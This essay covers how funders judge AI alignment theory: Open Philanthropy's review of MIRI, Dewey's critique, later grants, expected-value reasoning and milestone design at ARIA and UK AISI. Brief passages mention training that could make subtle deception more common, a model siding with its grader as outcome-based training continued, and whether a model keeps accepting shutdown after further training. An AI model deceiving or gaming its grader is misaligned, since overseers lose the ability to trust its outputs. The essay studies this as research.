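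The framework has reached the first level, and it makes a prediction at the second that nobody has directly tested on large models. It may reach the third level before the others, because some of its developers work at companies that train the largest models and could make the change it would suggest. Soubki and colleagues propose a similar change, which is to reduce the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait, but they haven't tried it. The obvious risk is that a detector would miss subtler cases of deception, so those answers would keep their full reward and training would make that kind of deception more common.

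## What expert review can show: Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI

A funder that cannot yet test a theory can ask experts to review it. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, did this in 2016 with MIRI's agent foundations work and published many of the reviews. Its assessment is still the best-documented attempt by a funder to judge this kind of theory.

### How the review worked

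MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour results by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more researcher would add much. All five were in the area of highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth with how a computer system could reason reliably about programs similar to itself.

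Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers. Open Philanthropy also consulted four technical advisers, the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each written paper. MIRI wanted to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a full day.

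Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the two panels different jobs. His email to MIRI appears in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). The outside reviewers judged the argument, its novelty and difficulty, and what it added to the understanding of reasoning under "deductive limitations", when there is no time to work out every consequence. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much more work like this would help with AI risk. This division was sensible because a professor who studies prediction algorithms has no special knowledge of AI risk.

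The form for outside reviewers included a question about how long it would take someone else to get the same results. A reviewer might answer that a graduate student could do it in a month, or that only a few people in the field could do it in six months. Such answers are much easier to compare than marks out of ten.

### Agreement about quality

Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers on both panels found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof-checking software. It concerns a program that may install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe, with each new version bound by the same rule. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent logical system of the usual strength can prove its own consistency, so a program can't simply prove a copy of itself safe. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool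 in which each version assumes slightly less than the one before, which allows any chosen number of updates.

The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the tool on a real self-updating program.

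The paper that did worst was "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later. One outside reviewer thought an expert could reproduce its results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The second reviewer knew of no other work on unbounded delays, but the first cited a 2013 paper that already allowed for them. The first also found gaps in the proofs, and MIRI posted a note to fill them.

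A funder mostly needed to know whether the result was hard to get, so these disagreements mattered less than they would to a journal editor. Both reviewers thought the result was easy to get, and Soares agreed.

The advisers compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Gregory Lewis, otherwise a critic of MIRI, thought this harsh because the five results were only a selection.

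### What the outsiders missed

Another paper, "Inductive Coherence", describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A reviewer objected that the running time grows double-exponentially, roughly like 2^(2^n), which already has 309 digits at n = 10. Soares saw this as progress, because no computer could run the existing ideal methods, however long it had. The reviewer wanted help with practical decisions, whereas MIRI was trying to define good reasoning.

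MIRI also thought the two papers were interesting mainly as a pair. The method in "Inductive Coherence" keeps probabilities consistent with logic, so the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 1. The method in the other paper learns from patterns, so given many digits of π, it would assign a distant digit the same chance of being a 3 as a 5. MIRI was surprised that the obvious ways of doing these two things were incompatible. The confidential fifth result, called logical induction, came from reconciling them. One adviser noticed that the conflict might be more interesting than the paper under review, but the review forms covered each paper separately. A funder who wants to judge a programme should ask some reviewers to read a whole line of work, even if this means paying for fewer reviews.

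Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned Open Philanthropy against looking for impressive mathematics. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have cores so simple that a reviewer would think anyone could have come up with them, and he saw MIRI's complicated proofs as a sign that its researchers were still confused. The shutdown theorem supports his view, since it is useful and close to trivial. But many simple results are useless, and his argument doesn't help a funder identify the useful ones.

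### Why they disagreed about relevance

Two advisers assessed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper for its bearing on AI safety. Both thought it made progress on the problem MIRI had set. One rated it about as promising as other safety research, and the other less promising. Both doubted that the problem would arise, because they thought practical AI systems were unlikely to reason by proving theorems.

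Soares didn't expect advanced AI to be based on logic either. He traced the disagreement to how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and to whether basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first. Neither question is about the paper, and skill in logic or machine learning is little help in answering them. A funder would learn more by asking each reviewer for a separate estimate on such questions, so that it doesn't mistake a disagreement about the future for one about the work.

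Overall, the advisers thought that solving the agenda's problems would probably not be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought that solutions would help but be hard to find. The advisers as a group agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that MIRI's research agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, though it called the second conclusion particularly tentative.

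Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been among the first to explain the alignment problem in detail, it attracted people to the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. It had also begun a second agenda, on machine learning, which might turn out better. Open Philanthropy also gave some weight to how little it knew. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and few other funders would step in if the sceptics were wrong.

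Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the one that best signalled its attitude. So the review explains why the grant wasn't larger much better than it explains why Open Philanthropy made one at all.

### Dewey's analysis

Open Philanthropy had left out the details of its reasoning. Dewey supplied his own a year later in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). He began with the best case for HRAD he could construct after many conversations with MIRI:

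1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers should therefore understand what they are doing before they build such a system, starting with that account.

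He saw this as an argument for basic science. Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein and Turing had all started out dissatisfied with existing explanations and had found things nobody could have predicted. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, but he doubted that HRAD would fix the problem in time to help.

Dewey's main doubt was about applicability, which he put at 25% with a question mark. HRAD aims at what he called a complete axiomatic description, a set of principles that fully describes some aspect of reasoning. He could not find a case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design one that avoided it. AIXI came closest to being such a description. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but that is a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI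 hoped for.

Dewey also thought that good basic science of AI would have won over more AI researchers. The best objection he knew was the reception of MIRI's decision theory in philosophy. The few philosophers he knew to have studied it seriously thought it a significant advance, yet it had few advocates in the profession, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. The same could be true of HRAD, but he thought it less likely because the advisers had talked with him at length, understood why alignment mattered and were still unconvinced.

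Because of these two doubts, Dewey had about a 20% credence that HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI, if it reached a high level of maturity and researchers did relatively little other alignment work. He then considered a rival approach, drawn largely from Christiano's writing, in which developers train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. Dewey put a 75% chance, again with a question mark, on other research of this kind being more promising than HRAD. After accounting for that research, he lowered his credence that HRAD would be very helpful to about 10%.

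That was still enough for him to want some HRAD work to continue, since few others would pay for it. He also gave weight to the optimism of MIRI's researchers, who had a good record of thinking about AI risk. He thought it would be a mistake to assign only a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his.

Dewey also explained what would change his mind. His estimate would most likely rise if someone tried to apply a complete axiomatic description to a real system. In the discussion he suggested AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which in effect guesses the results of calculations too long to finish. A theory of logical uncertainty might show how such a program could fail. Serious problems with learning from people would also make him more optimistic about HRAD, though more pessimistic about alignment. He was unsure how many new advocates it would take to change his mind, and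 thought it would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

### The replies

Soares answered that HRAD was meant to prevent choices that look small early in a design but cause serious problems later. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He didn't expect every flaw to be catastrophic, and thought a badly flawed design would most likely just fail to work. He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps, because it mostly combined ideas that researchers already used. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes.

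Dewey asked for an example of a kind of failure that some part of HRAD would address. MIRI's side answered that parts of HRAD usually don't match kinds of failure in a simple way, and that better understanding should help with many failures at once. This may be true, but nobody can check it until that understanding exists.

Another commenter questioned Dewey's demand for completeness. Programs that share data often corrupt it or wait for each other forever, so engineers use a special logic to state how such programs should take turns. The logic covers only that part of the software's behavior, but it helps engineers design and check it. A theory of one aspect of an AI system's reasoning might be useful in the same way.

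One reader worried that the rival approach looked better only because fewer people had examined it. Christiano, who was then almost the only person working on it, replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticize, and that MIRI would face many of the same problems.

The same reader noticed that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI, which had also received an Open Philanthropy grant, apparently without comparable scrutiny from HRAD researchers. Someone answered that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better. The original reader replied by listing other people who knew it well.

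In such a small field, it is hard to find reviewers who are both expert and independent. The advisers may have doubted HRAD because they understood machine learning better than MIRI did, or because they had already committed their careers to machine learning. A funder can at least have each side review the other's proposals.

### Logical induction and the larger grants

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. A ticket on a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for tickets on distant digits of π being 7, although only a tenth of the digits are sevens. A trader who sells these tickets can make an average of 10 cents on each indefinitely. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI constructed prices that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can exploit for unlimited profit while risking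 only a limited sum. If there is no quick way to predict the digits, the price has to settle at 10 cents. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it both learns from patterns and takes account of logical relations between statements. The methods in the two earlier papers each did only one of these.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It credited this largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. Its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy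 Project*, the $1.25 million a year was half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to spend usefully, and it depended on other donors providing the rest.

One enthusiastic review can reasonably outweigh several unenthusiastic ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outstanding researcher has a 15% chance of being enthusiastic about unusual theoretical work if it is valuable and a 5% chance if it is worthless. A funder who initially gives the work a 20% chance of being valuable should lower that only to 18% after an unenthusiastic review, but raise it to 43% after an enthusiastic one.

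However, the strength of this evidence depends on how many people the funder asked. If nine other equally qualified researchers had independently reviewed the work and been unmoved, the same enthusiastic review would leave the funder only 22% confident. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was comparably excited, so there were at least some unenthusiastic opinions, but it didn't say how many.

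The next grant gives even less information about the research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) reports a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, an amount set by a committee that combined its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before. It made a further grant of $7,703,750 in 2020. The published reasons don't support reading these payments as a sign that reviewers had steadily warmed to the theory.

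### Two bets on the next review

After the 2016 grant, Lewis argued that "MIRI isn't doing very good research" was a simpler explanation of the reviews than "reviewers don't understand it". He bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy would not evaluate MIRI's research more favourably in its next review. Lewis conceded after the 2017 grant, and Shulman gave the money to MIRI.

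Lewis lost a similar bet to Ben Pace, who described it in *Bet payoff 1 OpenPhil MIRI grant increase*. Lewis had bet that for two years Open Philanthropy would report neither more confidence in MIRI's impact nor a larger grant, and he lost within four months.

The bets made the disagreement precise, but they tested only what one funder would do next. Pace thought the bets depended on which experts each of them trusted, with Lewis relying on academic journals and leading figures and Pace relying on MIRI. A commenter replied that people can easily find out who has status in a field but struggle to find out who brings it closer to the truth. This difficulty also applies to Open Philanthropy's deciding review, which carried so much weight partly because of the reviewer's standing with other machine learning researchers.

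### Looking back from 2026

Soares's forecasts of the reviews are the easiest to score. He gave each of the three papers whose reviews later became public between an 8% and a 20% chance of a "good" verdict from outside reviewers. Two got lukewarm or poor reviews, as he expected, but Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which he had given only 10%, did well. He had also said he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws, but one reviewer believed there were some. Overall, he understood the likely reactions to MIRI's work fairly well, which makes it harder to argue that he was simply out of touch with the wider field.

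The advisers were right to plan for deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Their expectation that HRAD would be of little use for such systems has also held up so far. An early contributor to agent foundations calls it "an extremely fun field" without much connection to the AI that companies are developing now, in the discussion of *What just happened?*, a retrospective on alignment research. The experiments on shutdown don't count against the advisers, because Dewey treated corrigibility as separate from HRAD and thought other researchers had always found corrigibility more promising.

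Nobody can score Dewey's 10% estimate in the same way, because it was about what HRAD would do if it matured, and it never did. Even if HRAD had matured and failed, someone who gave it a 10% chance should have expected that failure.

Dewey's preference for learning from people looks better, but the evidence is mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes its author as less worried than a few years ago, mainly because of how language models turned out, but includes a guess that only 10% to 20% of the work is done. Dewey's argument depended on people approving the steps of a system's reasoning. Developers now often reward the final result instead, and Højmark and colleagues found that a model sided more with its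 grader as such training went on. The success of language models therefore doesn't show that his proposal works for systems much more capable than people.

MIRI's withdrawal from agent foundations in 2024 doesn't settle the matter either, since its leaders did not conclude that the alternatives were safe. One of Soares's two hopes looks mistaken, since basic research did not change the kind of AI that companies built. It is still an open question whether people can align very capable systems without understanding their reasoning.

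The research that reviewers preferred may also have done harm that they didn't count. In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected safety research to work best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning. Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers who worked this way helped the leading companies advance towards very powerful AI. If he is right, comparing only the benefits of HRAD and other research left out a large harm done by the other research. But some of his readers think the companies would have advanced anyway, and that working this way produced at least some good safety research.

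Giving MIRI more money might itself have been risky. Wei Dai objects that a larger grant in 2016 would have supported a plan to build self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo replies that the plan's first step was to solve agent foundations, so failing at that step did little damage. Dai cites a plan from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction and what a former employee later told him. This evidence gives funders a reason to ask what a theory group would do if it succeeded, but it doesn't establish how MIRI would have spent the money.

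## Deciding how much to fund, and when to stop

After collecting expert reviews, a funder still has to decide how much to give. Open Philanthropy had its reviews of MIRI and still thought it could defend a very wide range of grant sizes. A short calculation can show which guess the decision depends on and how much it is worth paying to improve that guess, though it can't remove that much uncertainty.

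### A rough calculation

Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes, a theory of agency or a set of experiments on existing models. They cost the same and would lower the risk from AI by the same amount if they succeeded. The figures here are invented. The funder gives the theory a 30% chance of maturing in time. If it matures, it has a 25% chance of fitting the systems that companies build, which was also Dewey's guess for HRAD. If it fits, there is a 50% chance that developers adopt it. The chance of getting through all three steps is

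0.3 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0375

The experiments have a 5% chance of success, so the funder should choose them.

But the two are close. With the other guesses unchanged, the theory would be the better choice if its chance of fitting real systems were above a third, or if its chance of maturing in time were above 40%. It would also be the better choice if its success were worth twice as much, perhaps because it would apply to systems far more capable than those the experiments could cover. Few people can reliably tell a 25% chance from a 35% chance on a question like this, so the funder should try to learn more before committing the money.

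### What a test is worth

The guess about fit is probably the easiest of the three to check early. Suppose an experiment on small trained models would either raise the funder's estimate from 25% to 60% or lower it to 5%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates must average 25%, so the higher one has about a 36% chance.

| Result of the test | Chance | Theory's chance of success | What to fund |
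|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 36% | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9% | The theory |
| Bad | 64% | 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.75% | The experiments, at 5% |

A funder who runs the test and follows the result has an overall chance of success of

0.364 × 0.09 + 0.636 × 0.05 ≈ 0.065

compared with 0.05 for choosing the experiments straight away. If the chance of success is proportional to the money spent, the funder could use up to about 22% of the budget on the test and still come out ahead. On a grant of £1 million, that is roughly £220,000.

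A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If this one could only move the 25% to 20% or 30%, the theory would have a 4.5% chance at best, and the funder would still choose the experiments. A slow test can also fail to change the decision. If waiting for the result halved the theory's chance of maturing in time, even a good result would leave the theory with a 4.5% chance.

### How such calculations mislead

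The path from a theorem to a safer system had six links, and a funder could estimate the probability of each and multiply them. At 80% per link the total is 26%, and at 60% it is under 5%. People rarely feel sure enough to go above 90%, so anyone who divides a plan into enough steps can make it look hopeless. Each estimate also has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, developers should be more likely to adopt a mature theory that fits real systems than an average one.

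An estimate from a single chain can also be too low, because one theory may have several uses. It might guide the design of new systems, supply a test for existing ones and give regulators a reason to refuse a release. If these three uses were fully independent and each had a 3.75% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 11%. But all three depend on the theory maturing and fitting real systems. If only adoption is independent, the chance is 0.3 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.5³), or 6.6%, which is still enough to favor the theory over the experiments.

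The most common abuse is probably to choose the inputs after deciding on the answer. A supporter who adds ten percentage points to each of the original three guesses gets 8.4%, and a critic who subtracts ten gets 1.2%. Each change would look reasonable alone. A funder can make this harder by asking different people for each number, in writing, before anyone multiplies them.

### Spreading the money

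Funders can usually spread their money across several programmes. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, which brings scientists from other fields into AI safety. The donor works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. AI companies and MATS already supported a good deal of applied work, so the donor wanted to back neglected, speculative research that might be critical if the usual methods failed. The donor admitted not really knowing how to evaluate such research, and left the choice of projects to PIBBSS.

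PIBBSS had supported the computational mechanics project that found a fractal inside a small transformer. That is a real success, though the donor chose it as a highlight afterwards. The argument is a good reason to put some money into speculative research, but it doesn't help with choosing between speculative projects.

Spreading funding across projects helps less when the projects rely on the same assumption. Ten independent projects with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. Suppose instead that all ten rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true, and that each project has a 50% chance of success if it is true and none if it is false. Each project still has a 5% chance, but the chance of at least one success falls to 10%. Splitting the ten evenly between two unrelated assumptions of this kind raises it to 18%.

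The average number of successful projects is 0.5 in every case. Spreading funding across different assumptions is still worthwhile because the first method that works matters more than the second. A funder should therefore count the separate assumptions its projects rely on, rather than the number of projects.

Resolution, a new nonprofit, describes its work as a portfolio of bets on theory and experiments, "all of which could fail". It plans to cover learning theory, game theory and ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and it expects partial results in one area to fill gaps in another. One way to supervise such systems is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Game theorists might prove that debate is safe once both sides play as well as possible, but the proof is useless if training never gets them to that level. Learning theory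 might settle whether training can do so.

This is a good reason to have the researchers in one building, but it also makes their bets less independent. The research directors all report to Geoffrey Irving, and the areas share a funder and a plan to speed up the research with AI. A method that needs results from two areas also fails if either area doesn't produce them.

Experienced researchers may be scarcer than money. Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and it acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers is already holding up new organisations. Its own hiring may worsen that shortage, and it doesn't plan to take on people who still need much mentoring. When researchers are this scarce, the field's main sacrifice in funding a grant is the work its hires would otherwise have done. Comparing grants only in pounds or dollars misses, for example,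 what the field loses when a theorist leaves a promising experimental project.

People also disagree about how easy it is to stop funding a research programme. Some think funders should keep uncertain programmes going because ending research is easier than starting it. Others think stopping is hard because people defend the work they are paid to do, particularly when outsiders can't judge it, as is often the case with theory.

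A British case gives some support to the second view. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, runs the Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, describes a competition for machine learning teams that was about to close. He thought that probably no team would deserve the money, because ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he wanted to fund. Even so, he did not consider cancelling the competition until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA then quickly cancelled it. But the main grant had not been awarded, so nobody had to close a working research group, which would have been much harder.

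### Milestones for theory without a product

Funding is easier to stop if everyone has agreed beforehand on what would count as a reason to stop. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals in mathematical theory, is a useful model because it did not ask for a product. Applicants had to choose a problem that was "plausibly critical", meaning that the best plan for the whole programme might well require solving it. They had to define success partly by formal criteria, such as proving three properties of a construction, and say when they expected an answer. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) also asked applicants to list the known risks and unknowns in the way.

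ARIA asked how long the answer would take "if the answer is positive", but not when to conclude that it is negative. Failure to find a proof is evidence of a negative answer, but its strength depends on how soon a proof was expected. Suppose a funder gives a conjecture a 50% chance of being true and provable, and thinks that if it is, the team has a 60% chance of proving it within two years. After two years without a proof, the funder should lower the 50% to 29%. If the team had only a 10% chance of finishing in that time, the funder should lower it only to 47%. A funder therefore needs intermediate questions that a project on track would answer fairly soon.

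The following invented milestones are for a theory of whether a model that accepts shutdown in tests will still accept it after further training.

| Month | Question | Continue if | Stop or change course if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Does the definition of accepting shutdown fit clear cases? | It gives sensible answers on 20 examples chosen by an outsider | Every awkward example needs its own exception |
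| 18 | Is the main theorem true? | The team has a proof, or a counterexample that shows which assumption to change | It has neither, and no smaller result |
| 24 | Do small trained models behave as predicted? | Another team confirms a prediction that simpler explanations don't make | The prediction fails although the assumptions hold |
| 36 | Would anyone act on the result? | A developer names a decision and tries the method | No developer can name one |

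A counterexample counts as progress here because the team learns something about the problem from it. If only proofs earned more funding, researchers would have a reason to choose easy theorems.

Researchers often discover that they started with the wrong question, and a good plan has to allow for that. ARIA let teams change problems after discussing the change with the programme director. But each change can give a team more time before it has to show results, as happened when the vortex theorists kept adjusting their model of the atom. A funder could allow one change freely and treat a second as a new application that competes with the others.

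Some theorists will object that milestones favour work that gives quick feedback. In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a reader doubted that Carnot or Shannon would have described their work as depending on immediate feedback from existing systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Its research director said it would, and thought both had benefited from the practical engineering of their day. The history of steam engines and telephone lines supports the director's view of their work. Turing and Euler are better examples for the objection, but neither was seeking funding for work meant to improve safety.

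After two years of work at PIBBSS, its co-founder Nora Ammann was not entirely happy with the concrete results and wanted more feedback. She had seen many intriguing theoretical ideas that never became useful because the researchers had no way to tell where to go next. She proposed "Idea Readiness Levels", modelled on the scale engineers use to describe how close a technology is to working. The aim would be to move an idea from the lowest levels to the middle of the scale, where outsiders can see some evidence for it, which a theory group can do without a product.

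Someone also has to judge whether a team has met its milestones. ARIA planned to survey its funded teams confidentially twice a year about whether they used one another's results. It intended to use the answers to approximate each team's Shapley value, a game theory measure of how much a member contributes to a group. If two teams' results are worth 10 together and nothing apart, each gets credit for 5. The weakness of this method is that theorists can use one another's work for decades without affecting anything else, so the vortex theorists would have scored well. ARIA also asked whether outsiders were excited about the results, though excitement is much weaker evidence than use.

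A stopping rule is also easier to apply if it doesn't seriously harm the people it affects. Researchers who know that a bad result will end their salaries next month have a strong incentive to make it sound encouraging. Paying them for six months to write up what failed would reduce that pressure and save the next team from repeating the work.

### What current funders ask for

Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The funder gave final confirmation six weeks after the first conversation. Its 2016 grant to MIRI, which followed reviews by outside experts, was less than 1/300 the size.

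The speed is defensible if dangerous systems may be only a few years away, and Resolution's founders have more of a record in machine learning than MIRI's theorists did. But the two published conditions on the $52 million are about growth, and an organisation could meet both without showing that any of its theories fits a real system.

Resolution's idea of use is also unusually broad. It hopes either to justify more confidence in advanced AI or to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard. It chose to stay independent of the AI companies partly so that it could warn people loudly if it found such obstacles. Such a warning could be very valuable, since it might persuade a government to hold back a release. But if both outcomes count as results, the funder needs another way to recognise a project that has produced neither. Resolution says that no theory nonprofit has yet affected how deep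 learning works at the scale of the largest models, and a funder could hold Resolution to the same standard.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for grant applicants, itself traces much of the path from research to use. It describes 21 research areas and explains why Open Philanthropy wants work on them. A star marks the favourites, and a dagger marks areas with a high bar for funding. Applicants have to meet specific criteria in each area. For example, a proposal about misbehaving models should concern models that pursue a bad goal competently. Simple mistakes don't qualify, because Open Philanthropy expects them to disappear as models improve.

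Open Philanthropy's guide lists 21 research areas, including theoretical approaches to alignment. A published list saves applicants from inventing a use for their work, but it works best for problems the funder already understands. The guide opens with four starred areas, all of which involve testing or training existing models.

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), leaves more of the argument to applicants. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team, and whether the proposal is "actionable". For the last, applicants must propose tangible outputs and explain how people will hear about the findings or apply them. UK AISI received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. It reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that its staff then helped the shortlisted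 applicants explain more clearly how their work would have an effect.

This helps mathematicians and economists who have never had to explain a safety use. But a persuasive path in the final proposal may then owe a lot to the funder's own staff. UK AISI partly dealt with this by having a panel separate from those advisers assess the full applications.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first 60 grants on 20 February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. Their involvement could help results reach the people who train models, but it also gives the companies an interest in which problems look important.

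UK AISI pays grants monthly in arrears against milestone reports and checks at the end whether each project has delivered the agreed work. The reports give it regular chances to notice trouble, but a team can deliver every promised paper without changing anyone's decision. The fund had promised to take new applications in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although other academic grants would follow. Because the fund plans one round at a time, a theorist can't rely on it to support ten years of work on a problem.

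ARIA has changed its plans the most. Under the original plan for Safeguarded AI, people would describe the relevant part of the world mathematically and specify what counts as harm. An AI system would then act only if there was a proof that the chance of harm stayed below an agreed limit. Ammann, who was running the programme by May 2026, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI* for revising the plan that month. AI had advanced faster than expected, and governments seemed less likely to agree in time that powerful systems should operate only with such checks. ARIA moved the £18 million from the cancelled competition to mathematical tools for proving that software and machines behave as specified. The first applications will be in cybersecurity.

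The new use is easier to test. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, has teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the teams use the last week to review the results and choose a harder target. ARIA won't fund projects without a plausible route to deployment, and it says technical success alone is not enough. A theorist would get more useful criticism from one such cycle than from most written reviews.

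However, the change has a drawback for safety, because secure software protects people from attackers, including those who use AI, but does little to stop a powerful system from pursuing the wrong goal. The tools were arguably general enough to remain useful after their original purpose changed, which is a real advantage in a field where plans go out of date within two years, though a sceptic could say that ARIA kept the theory and replaced its use. Someone who supported the original programme in order to control very capable AI should judge it again by its new aim.

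ARIA also built stopping points into its funding. The theorists it funded in 2024 had to apply again, alongside newcomers, for a second phase. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the teams that turn the theory into software have projects of 27 or 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 months on whether to continue.

### When theory speeds up AI

The rough calculation left out the harm a failed theory could do. A theory that never makes anything safer could still make AI systems more capable. If that did half as much harm as success would do good, a 10% chance of it would outweigh the theory's 3.75% chance of success. Experiments on existing models can have the same effect, so the funder should apply the same deduction to both.

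Richard Ngo argues that the words "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems much better than they describe research, which is a problem for funders who want to support alignment research and avoid capabilities research. Important discoveries tend to spread across fields in ways nobody planned. Physicists who studied the motion of the stars found laws that also applied to objects on Earth, and a breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses too. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Yudkowsky considers most existing alignment research useless or harmful, while Christiano has defended work on training from human feedback. Most machine learning research fits neither category, because it improves performance on narrow tasks.

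A critic of Ngo's proposed classifying research by the researcher's goal instead. Ngo answered that this would reward applicants for using the right words and exclude curious scientists who might make the most important discoveries. The critic then agreed that funders should judge whether a proposal seems useful for alignment, whatever its author intends. Stokes's questions had the same difficulty with motives.

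Ngo would prefer research that studies the worst a system might do rather than its average performance, and that tries to explain what happens inside the system rather than only how it behaves. The shutdown theorems do the first but not the second, since they can't explain the inner workings of any particular network.

Ngo also expects most research on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training, to be useful mainly for building better optimisers. One of the three projects that UK AISI chose to illustrate its first grants is about an optimiser. In it, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training easier to predict, so that developers can steer it towards aligned solutions. They will also test whether a change to the transformer makes training faster and improves performance. If only the transformer change works, an alignment fund will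 mostly have paid for better AI.

Supporters of theory respond to this worry by arguing that safety needs theory more than capabilities do. Companies can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping whatever works, but a safeguard for a very dangerous system has to work the first time. Theory has also contributed little to deep learning's progress over the past twenty years. One exception is muP, a mathematical method that lets developers choose training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

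The usual objection is that a deep theory of learning would advance capabilities as well as safety. A complete singular learning theory might lead to optimisers that find good solutions faster. Developers might use computational mechanics to understand why a model can't do something, and then build one that can.

I find the reply stronger than the answer, because the people who need a theory more may not be the first to use it. A company can start using a faster optimiser within weeks, whereas a safety method may cost it money and take years to gain acceptance. The record of the past twenty years is also awkward for supporters of theory, because if theory has hardly helped anyone build neural networks, it may not help much in making them safe.

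Some funders expect their work to improve AI and count this as a benefit. Dalrymple thinks AI companies could train their next models on ARIA's open tools and examples, making them better at proving that software is correct. He calls this a "win-win" because better models would then make the tools more valuable. He may be right about software, but skill at constructing long proofs could also help a model with other kinds of research, so the effect on risk depends on what else the companies use that skill for.

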